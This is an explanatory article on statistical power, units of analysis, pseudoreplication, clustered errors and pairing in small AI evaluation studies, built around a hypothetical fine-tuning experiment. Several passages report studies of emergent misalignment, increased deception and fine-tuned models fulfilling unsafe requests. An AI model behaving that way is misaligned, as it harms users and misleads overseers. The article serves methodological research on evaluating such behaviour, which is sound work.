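# Experimental design and statistical power in small AI evaluation studies

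## Statistical power and why small evaluations lack it

An AI evaluation tests how an AI system behaves, for instance how often it solves a task or gives a harmful answer. Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a stated size if the effect exists. Power rises with the size of the effect and the number of independent units, and falls as measurements get noisier.

Many AI evaluations have too few units. An evaluation unit is something researchers independently assign or sample, such as one trained model, one participant in a trial, or one red-team campaign (an organized attempt to make a system misbehave). Each can require a lot of money or time, so a study may have only a dozen.

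In the hypothetical example used throughout, a laboratory wants to know whether flawed training data make a model misbehave. It makes twelve copies of one model and chooses a share of flawed data for each (0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100%). It fine-tunes each copy, or trains it further, on data with that share of flaws, then gives every copy the same prompts and counts the unwanted answers. The share of flawed data is the dose, and the twelve copies are the units.

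### The basic terms

The outcome is the number the laboratory records for each unit. A copy that gives 30 unwanted answers to 200 prompts has an outcome of 15%. Running another 200 prompts on that copy would estimate its rate more precisely, but these repeats would not add a thirteenth copy to the sample.

The effect size is how much the outcome changes with the dose. If copies trained on clean data average 12% unwanted answers and copies trained on wholly flawed data average 30%, the effect is 18 percentage points. Statisticians often divide this by the standard deviation, the typical spread among units that received the same dose. If that spread is 10 points, the effect is 1.8 standard deviations. Whether an effect counts as small or large depends on the field. *Power Analysis is Essential* (Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, 2026) notes that psychologists call 0.2 standard deviations small,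 while an effect of about 0.01 can be a large win in website experiments.

The standard error is the spread of an estimate, not of the units. It measures how much the estimated difference would typically change if the laboratory trained a new set of copies and reran the whole study. A mean over six copies with a spread of 10 points has a standard error of 10/√6, or about 4 points.

The significance level is the false-alarm rate the laboratory accepts, which is how often it will conclude that flawed data make a difference when they have no effect. The usual choice is 5%.

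Degrees of freedom count the independent pieces of information that remain for estimating the noise. Twelve copies in two groups leave ten, because the analysis uses one to estimate each group's mean. The count matters because the laboratory has to estimate the true spread from the same few copies. With thousands of units, a difference is significant at the 5% level once it exceeds 1.96 estimated standard errors. With ten degrees of freedom the threshold is 2.23, and with two (two copies against two) it is 4.30.

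Power is the chance that the estimated difference exceeds this threshold, given a true difference of a stated size. At 80% power, four studies in five would find the effect. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes the minimum detectable effect as the result of the same calculation in reverse. The evaluator fixes the power, usually at 80%, and solves for the smallest true effect that the design can detect that often.

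### Six copies against six

Take the simplest use of the twelve copies, with six at a low dose and six at a high one. Write σ for the standard deviation among copies at the same dose. Each group mean has variance σ²/6, the variances of independent means add, and so the standard error of the difference is

σ × √(1/6 + 1/6) ≈ 0.58σ.

A two-sided test at the 5% level with ten degrees of freedom has 80% power only if the true difference is at least about 3.1 standard errors, which here is 3.1 × 0.58σ, or about 1.8σ.

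A difference of 1.8 standard deviations is very large. If outcomes follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen high-dose copy would score worse than a randomly chosen low-dose copy nine times in ten. With an effect of half a standard deviation, the high-dose copy would score worse about 64% of the time, and the design would detect the effect in only roughly one study in eight. Detecting it with 80% power takes 64 copies in each group.

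Kohavi and colleagues give a rule of thumb of n ≈ 16σ²/δ² units per group for 80% power, where δ is the minimum detectable effect. With six units per group, the rule gives a δ of 1.63σ, which is about a tenth too small because the rule treats the noise as known and uses the large-sample threshold. The main difficulty is that δ is squared, so halving the minimum detectable effect takes four times as many units.

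A twelve-unit study can still be useful if σ is small, because the smallest difference it can reliably detect is about 1.8σ. If σ is only 3 points among copies trained on the same dose, the design can detect a true difference of about 5.4 points, which may be good enough. But a team planning its first study of this kind rarely knows σ, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that a small pilot can understate it and make a weak design look adequate.

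### What a weak study does to a null result

The better-known problem with low power is that studies miss real effects, and readers may then take "not significant" to mean "no effect". *Memory Canonicalization* (2026) examines how the stored memories of language models drift from one model to another. In its pilot of 172 paired measurements, adding a disambiguation step changed the drift score by 0.009, which was not significant. But the minimum detectable effect was about 2.8 standard errors, or 0.033, several times the observed change. The paper estimates that detecting a change of 0.009 would require a sample ten to fifteen times as large, and correctly concludes that the data cannot distinguish a tiny effect from none. Few null results are reported with the calculations needed to support such a conclusion.

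*JudgeSense* (2026) makes the same check on a larger scale. It tests how much AI judges (language models that grade other models' answers) change their verdicts when someone rewords their instructions. On three of its four tasks, the reported effect was smaller than the minimum detectable effect in 36 of 68 comparisons. The paper therefore bases its main claims on pooled data, because "a small estimate from an underpowered cell is not evidence of a small effect".

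In both papers, comparing the minimum detectable effect with the *observed* effect adds little information beyond the p-value, because an estimate below the minimum detectable effect is just one less than about 2.8 standard errors from zero. It is more useful to compare the minimum detectable effect with the smallest effect that anyone would act on, chosen before the data come in. *JudgeSense* has a threshold of this kind, 0.02, but states that it was chosen after the first judge's results.

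### What a weak study does to a significant result

A significant result from a weak study doesn't show that the effect is strong enough to stand out from the noise, because the noise itself may have inflated the estimate. Suppose the spread among copies is 10 points, which gives the six-against-six comparison a standard error of 5.8 points. To be significant, the estimate has to exceed roughly 2.23 × 5.8, or 13 points. If the true effect is 5 points, the study can usually reach significance only by overestimating it more than twofold. Andrew Gelman and John Carlin described this problem in 2014 and distinguished two ways a significant estimate can be wrong, in magnitude and in sign.

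The table works out both for the example, assuming bell-shaped outcomes and a two-sided test at the 5% level.

| True effect (points) | Power | Average size of significant estimates (points) | Exaggeration | Significant estimates with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6% | 12.6 | 6.3 times | about 1 in 5 |
| 5 | 12% | 13.6 | 2.7 times | about 1 in 40 |
| 10 | 35% | 15.5 | 1.6 times | fewer than 1 in 1,000 |
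| 18 | 80% | 19.8 | 1.1 times | practically none |

In the first two rows, true effects of 2 and 5 points produce almost the same published number (third column), because the significance threshold determines how large an estimate must be to count as significant. Wrong signs occur mainly when power is very low, while exaggeration is still a problem at 35% power and does not fully disappear at 80%. In a simulation on Uncommon Ground, a University of Connecticut blog, sign errors also persisted under somewhat better conditions. The sign was wrong in 7 of 62 significant results in a run with a larger effect, and in 5 of 47 in a run with a sample of 100.

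The signal-to-noise ratio, the true effect divided by the standard error, determines a study's statistical power and how much its results tend to exaggerate the effect. *Let's Take About 15% Of The Top There* (2025) describes a study that inferred the distribution of this ratio across the medical trials in the Cochrane Database of Systematic Reviews, to see how exaggeration varies with the p-value. An evaluator can't observe the ratio in a single study because the true effect is unknown, and so has to use outside knowledge of what effects are plausible.

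Kohavi and colleagues, including Gelman, document a case where that knowledge existed. A 2023 marketing paper reported that rounding the corners of elements on a web page raised the click-through rate by 55%, with a p-value of 0.037. Lifts in this field are typically under 1%. Detecting even a 10% lift would have required more than 20,000 users per version, but the study had 474 visits to one version and 445 to the other. Three replications, each with between 1.9 and 2.8 million users, found lifts of 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%, none of them statistically significant. The replications used different sites from the original, so the true effects may differ, but they are very unlikely to differ by a factor of a hundred. The marketing paper also reported a laboratory comparison with only 65 participants, which gave its largest lift, 108%.

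Replication Index's *Gelman's Type-S Error* calls Gelman's use of sign errors a misunderstanding of hypothesis testing. It also calls his critique of psychologists outdated because it largely ignores a debate the field held in the 1990s. This dispute is about what significance tests are for and how psychologists use them. It doesn't affect the arithmetic in the table, which follows from the design and the threshold.

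### How common the problem is

*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) applied power analysis to existing papers and data sets in language processing, a field that had largely ignored it, and concluded that underpowered experiments were common. For several tasks in GLUE, then a popular set of language-understanding tests, the test sets were so small that most attempted comparisons with the best existing model would lack adequate power. The most common design for studies with human raters was too weak to detect small differences between models. Machine translation experiments were better powered. With a typical test set of 2,000 sentences, they had about 75% power to detect a difference of one point of BLEU, a score for overlap with reference translations.

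Those figures describe the models and tests of six years ago, but newer work finds similar shortfalls. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) reports that eight safety test suites have between 15% and 59% power to detect that one model has half the harm rate of another, when the higher rate is 1%. According to *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026), leaderboards still have no standard for what to publish beside a headline gap between two models. The paper proposes publishing the minimum detectable effect and the ratio of the actual number of prompts to the number needed to detect the gap.

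*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026), which introduces the software package evalstats, states that only 16% of over 400 published benchmark papers "report any statistics". The figure comes from *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review that began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. The reviewers narrowed these to 2,189 with keywords, used a language model to screen them down to 522, and had 29 experts read the rest. That left 445 papers, each of which introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark for language models. About 71 of them (16.0%) used "uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare the results". Evalstats itself does not report statistics on fewer than 15 items, so it would report none for the twelve copies in the example.

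That is narrower than "any statistics", since a paper could describe the spread of its scores and still not count if it drew no comparison with them. The review's recommendations use looser wording, describing the same 16.0% as the share that did any statistical testing. The coding was also somewhat rough. For the 46 papers that two reviewers read, agreement beyond chance averaged 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect, though this average covers all questions, not this one in particular. The sample also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review and everything after 2024. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) repeats the figure but notes that it does not mean all reported differences are noise, only that many appear without the analysis that a strong claim needs. Even with these limitations, a true share anywhere near 16% is very low.

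For agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with tools, the evidence is thinner. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) reports that many agent benchmarks give results from a single run per agent, with no confidence interval, standard error or replication. Moghadasi began the audit in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) out of frustration that two papers can report different numbers for the same model on the same benchmark, with no way to tell why. The audit is a pilot in which one auditor scored each paper once.

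Papers that omit error bars often cite cost as the reason. *Tracing the Cascade* (2026), which tests ten models on 1,295 scientific queries, says in its checklist that it reports single runs without error bars because of the "prohibitive computational cost" of multi-turn evaluation. The same checklist puts the cost of the full evaluation at about $350. A second run would presumably have cost about the same, and error bars for the variation across queries don't require one. Reporting has improved in the neighboring field of graph machine learning, where *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026) found that the share of papers reporting standard deviations rose from 36.4% in 2017 to roughly 80% since 2022. However, reporting standard deviations is not the same as calculating power, and a study can report one for every score and still lack the power to detect the effect it is looking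 for.

### Placing the units and coding the dose

Training more copies would increase power, but it is often too expensive. The alternative is to get more power from the existing twelve, which involves two decisions that are easy to confuse.

One design choice is how to divide the units among the doses. The laboratory can train six copies on clean data and six on wholly flawed data, two copies at each of the six doses, or anything in between. It must decide before training, and can change the allocation afterwards only by paying to train more copies.

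The laboratory also has to choose how to code the dose in the analysis. Suppose it has trained two copies at each of six doses. It can enter the dose as a number and test a single slope. It can group the doses into low (0 to 40%) and high (60 to 100%) and compare two groups of six copies. Or it can treat the doses as six unrelated categories and test whether any of their means differ. The twelve outcomes are the same in each case, but the tests have different power. Recoding requires no new data, so a laboratory can easily try all three, but if it reports only the best result, its false-alarm rate is no longer 5%.

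If every copy is at a dose of 0% or 100%, the slope test and the two-group comparison are the same test, with the same p-value. Coding the dose as a number therefore makes a difference only when the copies are spread over more than two doses. A regression on spread-out doses differs from a two-group comparison of the extremes in both where the doses are placed and how they are coded, so a difference in power between them cannot be attributed to regression alone.

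## What counts as one evaluation unit

The calculations so far have counted each of the twelve copies as one unit. But each copy answers 100 prompts, so the laboratory has 1,200 graded answers. Whether its sample size is twelve or 1,200 depends on what it wants to claim.

### The claim determines the unit

The narrowest claim is about one trained copy of a model and a fixed list of prompts. The copy generates its words partly at random, so it may answer the same prompt well one time and badly the next. The laboratory can average out this randomness by collecting several answers to each prompt.

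If the claim is about how the copy handles prompts of this kind, the list is only a sample of them, and another list might have been easier, so the laboratory needs more prompts.

A claim that flawed data make the model misbehave is about a way of training, so testing it requires more copies of the model, trained on the same data with different seeds. The seed is a number that controls the random parts of training, such as the order of the examples, and changing it produces a somewhat different copy. Testing a claim about language models in general requires more base models (the models from which training starts), and the example has only one.

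| Claim | What the study has to repeat | Units in the example |
|---|---|---|
| This copy, on these prompts | Answers to each prompt | The answers |
| This copy, on prompts of this kind | Prompts | 100 prompts |
| This base model, when trained on flawed data | Training runs | 12 copies |
| Language models in general | Base models | 1 base model |

The laboratory's question belongs in the third row because the laboratory assigns the dose to copies, not to prompts. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark for cultural values in language models, cites Abadie and colleagues for the general rule that sampling and assignment, not correlation alone, determine which observations researchers must group together. For studies with very few models, *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) advises describing the models tested and not generalizing to others.

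A unit can also include several related prompts. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) counts a prompt, its paraphrases and every answer to any of them as one unit. This reduces 670 rows of data to 52 units in one measurement and 195 rows to 75 units in another.

### Pseudoreplication

*Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments* (Hurlbert, 1984) named the mistake of counting the wrong thing as a replicate. Pseudoreplication means testing for a treatment effect as if the study had independent replicates when it has no replicates or they are not independent.

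In one of his examples, an ecologist wants to know whether maple leaves in a lake decompose faster at a depth of 1 meter than at 10 meters. She fills sixteen nylon bags with leaves, sinks eight at a single spot at each depth, and measures how much leaf material is lost after a month. A significant difference would show only that the two spots differ, and two spots at the same depth might have differed just as much. Each bag is a measurement of its spot, and the spots are the units, so the study has one unit per depth. Spreading the same sixteen bags over several spots at each depth would solve the problem.

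Hurlbert checked 176 experimental studies and found pseudoreplication in 27% of them, or 48% of those that used inferential statistics at all.

In the running example, the copies correspond to the spots and the prompts to the bags. Suppose the laboratory trains one clean copy and one flawed copy and tests each on 10,000 prompts. It can then show almost certainly that these two copies differ. But if the scores of copies trained on the same data have a standard deviation of 10 points, the difference between any two of them has a standard deviation of √2 × 10, or about 14 points. So a 14-point gap between the clean copy and the flawed one would be unsurprising even if the flaws had no effect.

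Hurlbert's 1993 retrospective on the paper, *Dragging Statistical Malpractice into the Sunshine*, listed three common forms of pseudoreplication: simple, temporal and sacrificial. In the simple form, a laboratory trains one copy per dose and counts each of its answers as a unit. In the temporal form, it tests one copy repeatedly during training and counts each test as a new unit. In the sacrificial form, it trains several copies per dose but pools their answers, which discards the information about how much copies differ. This form is the easiest to fix because it requires only a new analysis.

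Psychologists who study language models face the same problem. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) gives the example of 1,000 completions from one model analyzed as if they came from 1,000 participants. A related mistake is to compare two prompts using only one answer to each. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) points out that random variation between answers then looks like an effect of the wording.

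Schank objects to the concept of pseudoreplication in *Is Pseudoreplication a Pseudoproblem?*, arguing that the worry comes from misunderstandings of statistical independence and hypothesis testing. He has a point insofar as the data themselves are not at fault. Hurlbert also describes pseudoreplication as a mismatch between a design and an analysis, and the pooled answers are good evidence about these particular copies. Pooling would be harmless for the wider claim too if copies trained on the same data all behaved alike. In practice, we therefore need to know how much the copies differ and how much harm pooling does when they differ by that much.

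### More prompts or more copies

Each copy has a true rate of unwanted answers, the rate it would show over an unlimited number of prompts. Among copies at the same dose, write σ_B² for the variance of these true rates. The laboratory doesn't observe the true rate, because it puts only m prompts to each copy. If a single answer has variance σ_W², the average of m answers has variance σ_W²/m around the copy's true rate. The two errors are independent, so their variances add, and averaging over the n copies in an arm (the group at one dose) divides the sum by n:

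variance of an arm's mean = (σ_B² + σ_W²/m) / n

Extra prompts shrink only the second term in the brackets, while extra copies shrink everything.

If the standard deviation between copies is 10 percentage points, σ_B² is 100. If a copy gives unwanted answers 30% of the time, a single answer has variance 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, or 2,100 in squared percentage points. Averaging over 100 prompts reduces this to 21, so one copy's measured rate has variance 100 + 21 = 121. The mean of six copies has variance 121/6, or about 20.2. The difference between two such arms has twice that variance, so its standard error is √40.3, or about 6.4 points.

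| Copies per arm | Prompts per copy | Answers in total | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100 | 1,200 | 6.4 points |
| 6 | 1,000 | 12,000 | 5.8 points |
| 12 | 100 | 2,400 | 4.5 points |

Using ten times as many prompts reduces the standard error by about half a point, and no number of prompts would bring it below 5.8. Doubling the copies reduces it by almost two points. Adding prompts would help more than adding copies if the copies had a standard deviation of only 2 points. In that case, 1,000 prompts would reduce the standard error from 2.9 to 1.4 points, while doubling the copies would reduce it only to 2.0. Adding prompts is worthwhile until σ_W²/m is small compared with σ_B².

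The same numbers show what pooling does. The intraclass correlation is the share of the total variance that lies between copies, here 100/(100 + 2,100), or 0.045. That looks negligible. But Leslie Kish's formula for the design effect, which *GYROval* applies to language models, multiplies it by the number of answers per copy:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × intraclass correlation

With 100 prompts per copy, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.045, or about 5.5. The variance of the mean is 5.5 times what it would be for independent answers, so the 600 answers in an arm give the same precision as about 109 independent ones. With 1,000 prompts per copy, 6,000 answers are equivalent to about 129 independent ones, and adding more prompts cannot raise that number above 132.

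A laboratory that pools the answers would calculate a standard error of 2.7 points when the real one is 6.4. It would call any difference above 5.3 points significant, so if the flawed data had no effect, it would still report one in about 40% of studies instead of 5%. With 1,000 prompts per copy, that rate would be about 77%. Collecting more answers per copy makes this analysis worse because the calculated standard error keeps shrinking while the real one hardly changes.

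### How much training runs differ

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, measured the variation between training runs directly. They fine-tuned two small models (Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B) on two harmless data sets, five times each, changing only the seed. They put 440 unsafe requests to each resulting model and recorded the share it fulfilled. In the most extreme case, Llama after four passes through the Dolly data set, the share ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across seeds.

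For five normally distributed values, a range of 9 points corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly 4 points. Chance variation in individual answers accounts for at most 2 points (√(0.77 × 0.23/440)). Because variances add, this leaves a standard deviation of about 3.3 points between training runs. That is much less than the 10 points in the example, even though it comes from the widest gap in the study. With six runs per arm and this spread, a laboratory could detect a difference of about 7 points with 80% power. Pooling the answers would still be a mistake, because even an intraclass correlation of about 0.006 produces a design effect of almost 4 with 440 prompts.

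Fraser and colleagues also ran the test five times on a single fine-tuned model, which isolates the randomness in its answers. Many studies only have the resources for this second kind of repetition. *SHARD* (2026), which proposes a safety training method, kept its trained models fixed and drew new answers five times, and the win rate varied by a few points. In the notation above, this variation estimates σ_W but not σ_B, and the paper states that resampling does not replace retraining with new seeds.

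The differences can be large enough to change a conclusion. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes it misbehave on unrelated questions. They trained twelve open models on insecure and on secure code, with two seeds each, and an AI judge scored 720 answers per trained model from 0 to 10. They measured the effect as the difference in score between the secure and insecure versions.

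| Model | Effect with seed 100 | Effect with seed 200 | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06 | 4.42 | Both seeds |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 | 1.21 | Both seeds |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 | 2.06 | One seed |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 | 2.29 | One seed |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 | 1.00 | One seed |

The other seven models showed no significant effect with either seed (the count is six in the paper's text but seven in its table). A team that trained Llama-3.1-70B once would have reported either no significant effect or a strong one, depending on the seed. Across the five models in the table, the standard deviation between seeds is about 0.7 points, and the average effect is 1.8 points. That standard deviation is a rough estimate because it is based on only two runs per model and includes some noise from the answers. Seed 200 gave the larger effect in all five models. This may be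 chance, since one seed or the other would lead in all five about once in sixteen studies if both were equally likely to give the larger effect for each model. It may also mean that models trained with the same seed are not fully independent.

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) trained models on the same instructions using three random seeds and measured cognitive biases, such as being swayed by how a question is framed. Some bias scores were near zero with one seed and much higher with another. Averages over the seeds were more dependable.

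With a fixed budget, testing more combinations of models and data sets leaves less money for repeating each one. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) crossed eight models with thirteen data sets, and repeating all 104 combinations with several seeds would have cost substantially more. The paper acknowledges that its intervals do not capture the full variation between training runs. This does limited harm to findings based on many combinations, such as the increase in deception in most models, because random differences between runs partly cancel out. It is a bigger problem for the finding that models vary in susceptibility, because runs of the *same* model would also have varied.

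### Clustered standard errors

The simplest way to treat each copy as one unit is to average its scores over the prompts and analyze the twelve averages. If copies answer different numbers of prompts, or the analysis includes features of individual prompts, the laboratory may want to keep every answer. It can then use a hierarchical model, which estimates both variances, or correct the standard error for clustering.

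Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought clustered standard errors to language model evaluation. His subject is the second row of the table of claims, a given model on new questions, where the questions come in groups. A reading test, for instance, may ask several questions about each passage. For N questions with scores s and an overall mean s̄, his formula is

SE²(clustered) = SE²(naive) + (1/N²) × Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄)

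where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different questions from the same group. If a model tends to do well on all the questions about one passage and badly on all those about another, most of these products are positive and the standard error grows. If the questions in a group are unrelated, the products cancel out and the naive standard error is right.

Miller calculated clustered and naive standard errors for Anthropic models on three tests. The clustered error was 3.05 times the naive one on DROP, a reading test with about 16 questions per passage, 1.88 times on MGSM, which has 250 math problems in ten languages each, and 1.10 times on RACE-H, which has three or four questions per passage. The design effect is the square of this ratio. For groups of roughly equal size, it implies an intraclass correlation of about 0.5 on DROP, 0.3 on MGSM and 0.1 on RACE-H. An evaluator can't tell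 from the number of questions alone how much clustering matters.

### Too few clusters

The formula is reliable with many clusters. MGSM has 250, but the laboratory's study has only twelve, one for each copy. According to *Cluster-Robust Inference in Small Samples Using Bias Corrections* (2026), clustered standard errors tend to be too small when clusters are few, even if the total sample is large. *GYROval* cites about 50 clusters as the usual minimum and reports that a nominal 5% test has a false-alarm rate of 8 to 12% when comparing 11 to 20 models.

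Two errors appear in the comparison of six copies with six. First, the formula measures how far each copy lies from the mean of its arm, but that mean is calculated from the same six copies and so lies closer to them than the true mean does. This makes the uncorrected variance 5/6 of what it should be, and the standard error about 9% too small. Second, the usual test applies the large-sample threshold of 1.96 instead of the 2.23 for ten degrees of freedom. Together these errors raise the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 10%.

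Small-sample corrections deal with each problem separately. CR2 scales up the deviations so that the variance estimate is right on average, given an assumed pattern of errors. A second adjustment estimates the degrees of freedom and raises the threshold to match. *Small sample methods for cluster-robust variance estimation and hypothesis testing* (2016) found in its examples that the second adjustment matters more. It also matters more in the six-against-six comparison, where correcting only the standard error leaves a false-alarm rate of about 8% and correcting only the threshold leaves about 7%. Making both corrections gives the same result as an ordinary t-test on the twelve copy averages. A third option, the wild cluster bootstrap, simulates new data sets by randomly flipping the signs of the deviations, one whole cluster at a time.

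No correction adds information to a small sample. *Cluster-Robust Inference in Small Samples Using Bias Corrections* proposes a new correction. When each cluster is either treated or untreated, the bias that remains after this correction depends on the number of clusters in the smaller group. The correction would therefore work much worse with ten clean copies and two flawed ones than with six of each.

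The choice of cluster can affect whether a result is statistically significant. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) formed twelve teams of three AI traders from eight language models and had them trade in 1,772 simulated markets. The traders always took turns in the same order, and the third earned about £120 more per market than the second. The p-value for this difference was below 0.001 with standard errors clustered by market, but 0.076 with standard errors clustered by team, using CR2 and adjusted degrees of freedom. Several other effects, including that of telling the agents the results of earlier markets, were also significant only when the analysis ignored the teams.

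Galanis concludes that the significance of the £120 advantage depends on the assumed correlation structure. It may be clearer to say that it depends on the claim being tested. Clustering by market suits a claim about what these twelve teams would do in further markets, and the evidence for that claim is strong. For a claim about AI traders more generally, the unit is the team, and the evidence from twelve teams is suggestive. There may be fewer than twelve independent units, because some teams share members. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, trades in three teams.

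Galanis gives two reasons for not using more than 40 teams. More teams would have meant including weaker models, whose failures readers could easily dismiss, and would have required more than 12,000 markets. The first reason is a reasonable decision about which models the claim should cover. The second is less convincing, because each team could have played only some versions of the market. Spreading the same number of markets over more teams would have given a more precise estimate of the average across teams in general, according to the formula for an arm's mean.

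### Pairing and blocking

More units are not the only way to a smaller standard error. If two measurements have the same variance σ² and a correlation r, their difference has variance

σ² + σ² − 2rσ² = 2σ²(1 − r)

because whatever the two have in common cancels out. A correlation of 0.5 halves the variance, which is worth as much as doubling the number of units. A correlation of 0.9 is worth ten times as many.

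The easiest thing to share between models is the prompts. Questions that are hard for one model are mostly hard for others, so the models' scores on each question are correlated, and Miller calls the gain from analyzing the differences question by question "free". In his worked example, with a correlation of 0.5, he claims this reduces variance by one third, but his own formula gives one half. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) quantifies the gain for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. With separate standard errors for each model, two models near 50% accuracy must differ by about 11 percentage points for the difference to be significant. Pairing by problem reduces this to 8 points, and also averaging over repeated answers reduces it to between 2 and 4.

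However, sharing prompts does not reduce the variation between training runs. With six copies per arm and 100 prompts, sharing could at most remove the within-copy term. That would lower the standard error from 6.4 points to 5.8, the same minimum as with unlimited prompts.

In an example from Wang, two training runs, A and B, start from the same checkpoint (a saved state of a model) and are tested on the same 500 software engineering tasks. In a paired comparison with one answer per task, B leads by 1.7 standard errors. Averaging over five successive checkpoints increases the lead to 3.5 standard errors, which is strong evidence that B would also beat A on other tasks of this kind. But if A and B stood for two training methods, the study would have only one unit per method, and repeating both runs with new seeds could reverse the order. Wang also notes that a study that varies the seeds but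 always uses the same questions misses the noise from the choice of questions.

Giving training runs something in common reduces the noise between them. When base models differ a lot, the most effective thing to share is the starting model. Schreiber and Goldstein trained every base model on both secure and insecure code, so that differences in the models' initial behavior cancel out. To relate the effect to model size, they averaged over seeds and counted the 13 models (twelve open ones and GPT-4o) as 13 units, although their data include over a million responses. In the running example, all twelve copies already share a base model. The laboratory could also train its copies in pairs, one clean and one flawed, with the same seed and the same order of examples. This helps only if the seed affects both copies in the same direction, which the laboratory would have to check in a pilot.

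Pairing also reduces the degrees of freedom, which matters when units are few. Six pairs leave five degrees of freedom, compared with ten for two unpaired groups of six, so the critical t value rises from 2.23 to 2.57. If the two copies in a pair were uncorrelated, pairing would increase the minimum detectable effect from 1.8 to 2.0 standard deviations. The two designs have the same minimum detectable effect at a correlation of about 0.2. At a correlation of 0.9, the paired design can detect an effect of 0.64 standard deviations, for which an unpaired study would need about 40 copies in each group.

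Blocking extends pairing to more than two doses. The laboratory divides the units into sets that are alike in some respect and tests every dose within each set. With six doses and twelve copies, it could train and test one copy at each dose in the first week and repeat this in the second. This protects against changes over time, such as the hidden model updates that *From Prompts to Constructs* warns about. If the laboratory tested all the clean copies first and the provider of its AI judge then updated the judge, the update would look like an effect of the flawed data. Galanis had to accept a similar risk with the markets in which agents learned about earlier results, because he needed those results first. He used identical model versions in both waves but still describes the comparison as weaker than a randomized one.

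Most of his other comparisons are blocked by team, because every team traded under every condition. A team's general skill therefore cancels out when he compares markets with and without public comments. According to his simulations, this design can detect an effect of comments as small as 7% of the outcome's standard deviation, even with standard errors clustered by the twelve teams. But each team has only one level of intelligence, so he can't block by team when he studies the effect of intelligence, and he has only twelve values to compare.

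## Regression and group comparison when the relation is a straight line

With two copies at each of its six doses, the laboratory can test a slope, compare the low doses with the high ones, or use the omnibus test of an analysis of variance (ANOVA) to check whether any of the six means differ. The shape of the true relation determines which analysis has the most power. The simplest shape is a straight line. With a straight line, the average rate of unwanted answers in the example rises by 3.6 percentage points with each dose step, from 12% with clean data to 30% with wholly flawed data. The spread among copies at the same dose is again 10 percentage points.

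### One model with different numbers of parameters

Statistics courses tend to teach regression and ANOVA as separate techniques, but both are versions of the same linear model. In the regression, the outcome y of a copy trained at dose x is

y = a + bx + noise

with two parameters, the intercept a and the slope b. In the ANOVA, it is

y = m(x) + noise

where m(x) is a separate mean for each of the six doses, so there are six parameters. The straight line is the special case in which the six means lie on a line. The low-high split has two parameters again, one mean for each half.

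All three analyses use an F-test, which takes the ratio of the variation the dose explains to the remaining variation (the noise), each divided by its degrees of freedom. The slope test has one degree of freedom for the dose and ten for the noise, while the omnibus test has five for the dose and only six for the noise.

The noncentrality λ measures the true signal in such a test. It is the sum, over all copies, of the squared distance between the copy's true mean and the overall mean, divided by the noise variance σ². In the example, the sum is 454 and σ² is 100, so λ is about 4.5. The slope test and the omnibus test have the same λ, because on a straight line the slope accounts for all the differences between the means. But the omnibus test averages the signal over five degrees of freedom, four of which contain only noise.

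The low-high split loses some of the signal. The true means of the two halves are 15.6% and 26.4%, which gives a λ of only 3.5. The analysis counts the remaining 1.0 as noise because it treats the difference between a copy trained at 0% and one trained at 40% as random.

| Analysis of the same twelve copies | Degrees of freedom (dose, noise) | Power if the true effect is 18 points | Effect detected with 80% power |
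|---|---|---|---|
| Slope | 1, 10 | 48% | 26 points |
| Low against high | 1, 10 | 36% | 34 points |
| Omnibus test over six doses | 5, 6 | 17% | 47 points |

Six copies at each extreme would have 80% power, but because of their placement, not the coding.

### The comparison by Cottingham, Lennon and Brown

The best-known comparison of this kind is an ecology paper, *Knowing When to Draw the Line* (Cottingham, Lennon and Brown, 2005), which recommends regression over ANOVA for experiments with a continuous variable. In its running example, a fictional graduate student named Julie has 24 mesocosms (experimental ecosystems) and wants to know how light affects respiration in them.

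Their power calculation starts from R², the share of the variation in the outcome that the model explains. They convert it into a ratio of explained to unexplained variance and multiply by the number of units N:

λ = N × R² / (1 − R²)

The power is then the probability that an F statistic with this noncentrality exceeds the 5% threshold for its degrees of freedom.

In power curves for all balanced designs with one or two factors and either 24 or 48 units, the power of a one-factor regression for a given R² depends only on the number of units. The power of ANOVA falls as the same units are spread over more treatments. Eight treatments give ANOVA the same power whether they are eight levels of one factor or four levels of one factor crossed with two of another. Regression and ANOVA have equal power when a single factor has only two levels, and regression has more power in all other one-factor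 designs.

Julie chooses six light levels with four mesocosms each. According to the paper's power curves, ANOVA then has 80% power if R² is above 0.4. Calculating the threshold from the formula gives about 0.42, while a slope test on the same 24 units needs an R² of only 0.26 for the same power. The next table repeats the calculation for other sample sizes, with units always divided equally among six dose levels.

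| Units | λ needed, slope | λ needed, omnibus | Ratio | R² needed, slope | R² needed, omnibus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 9.7 | 30 | 3.1 | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| 24 | 8.6 | 17 | 2.0 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
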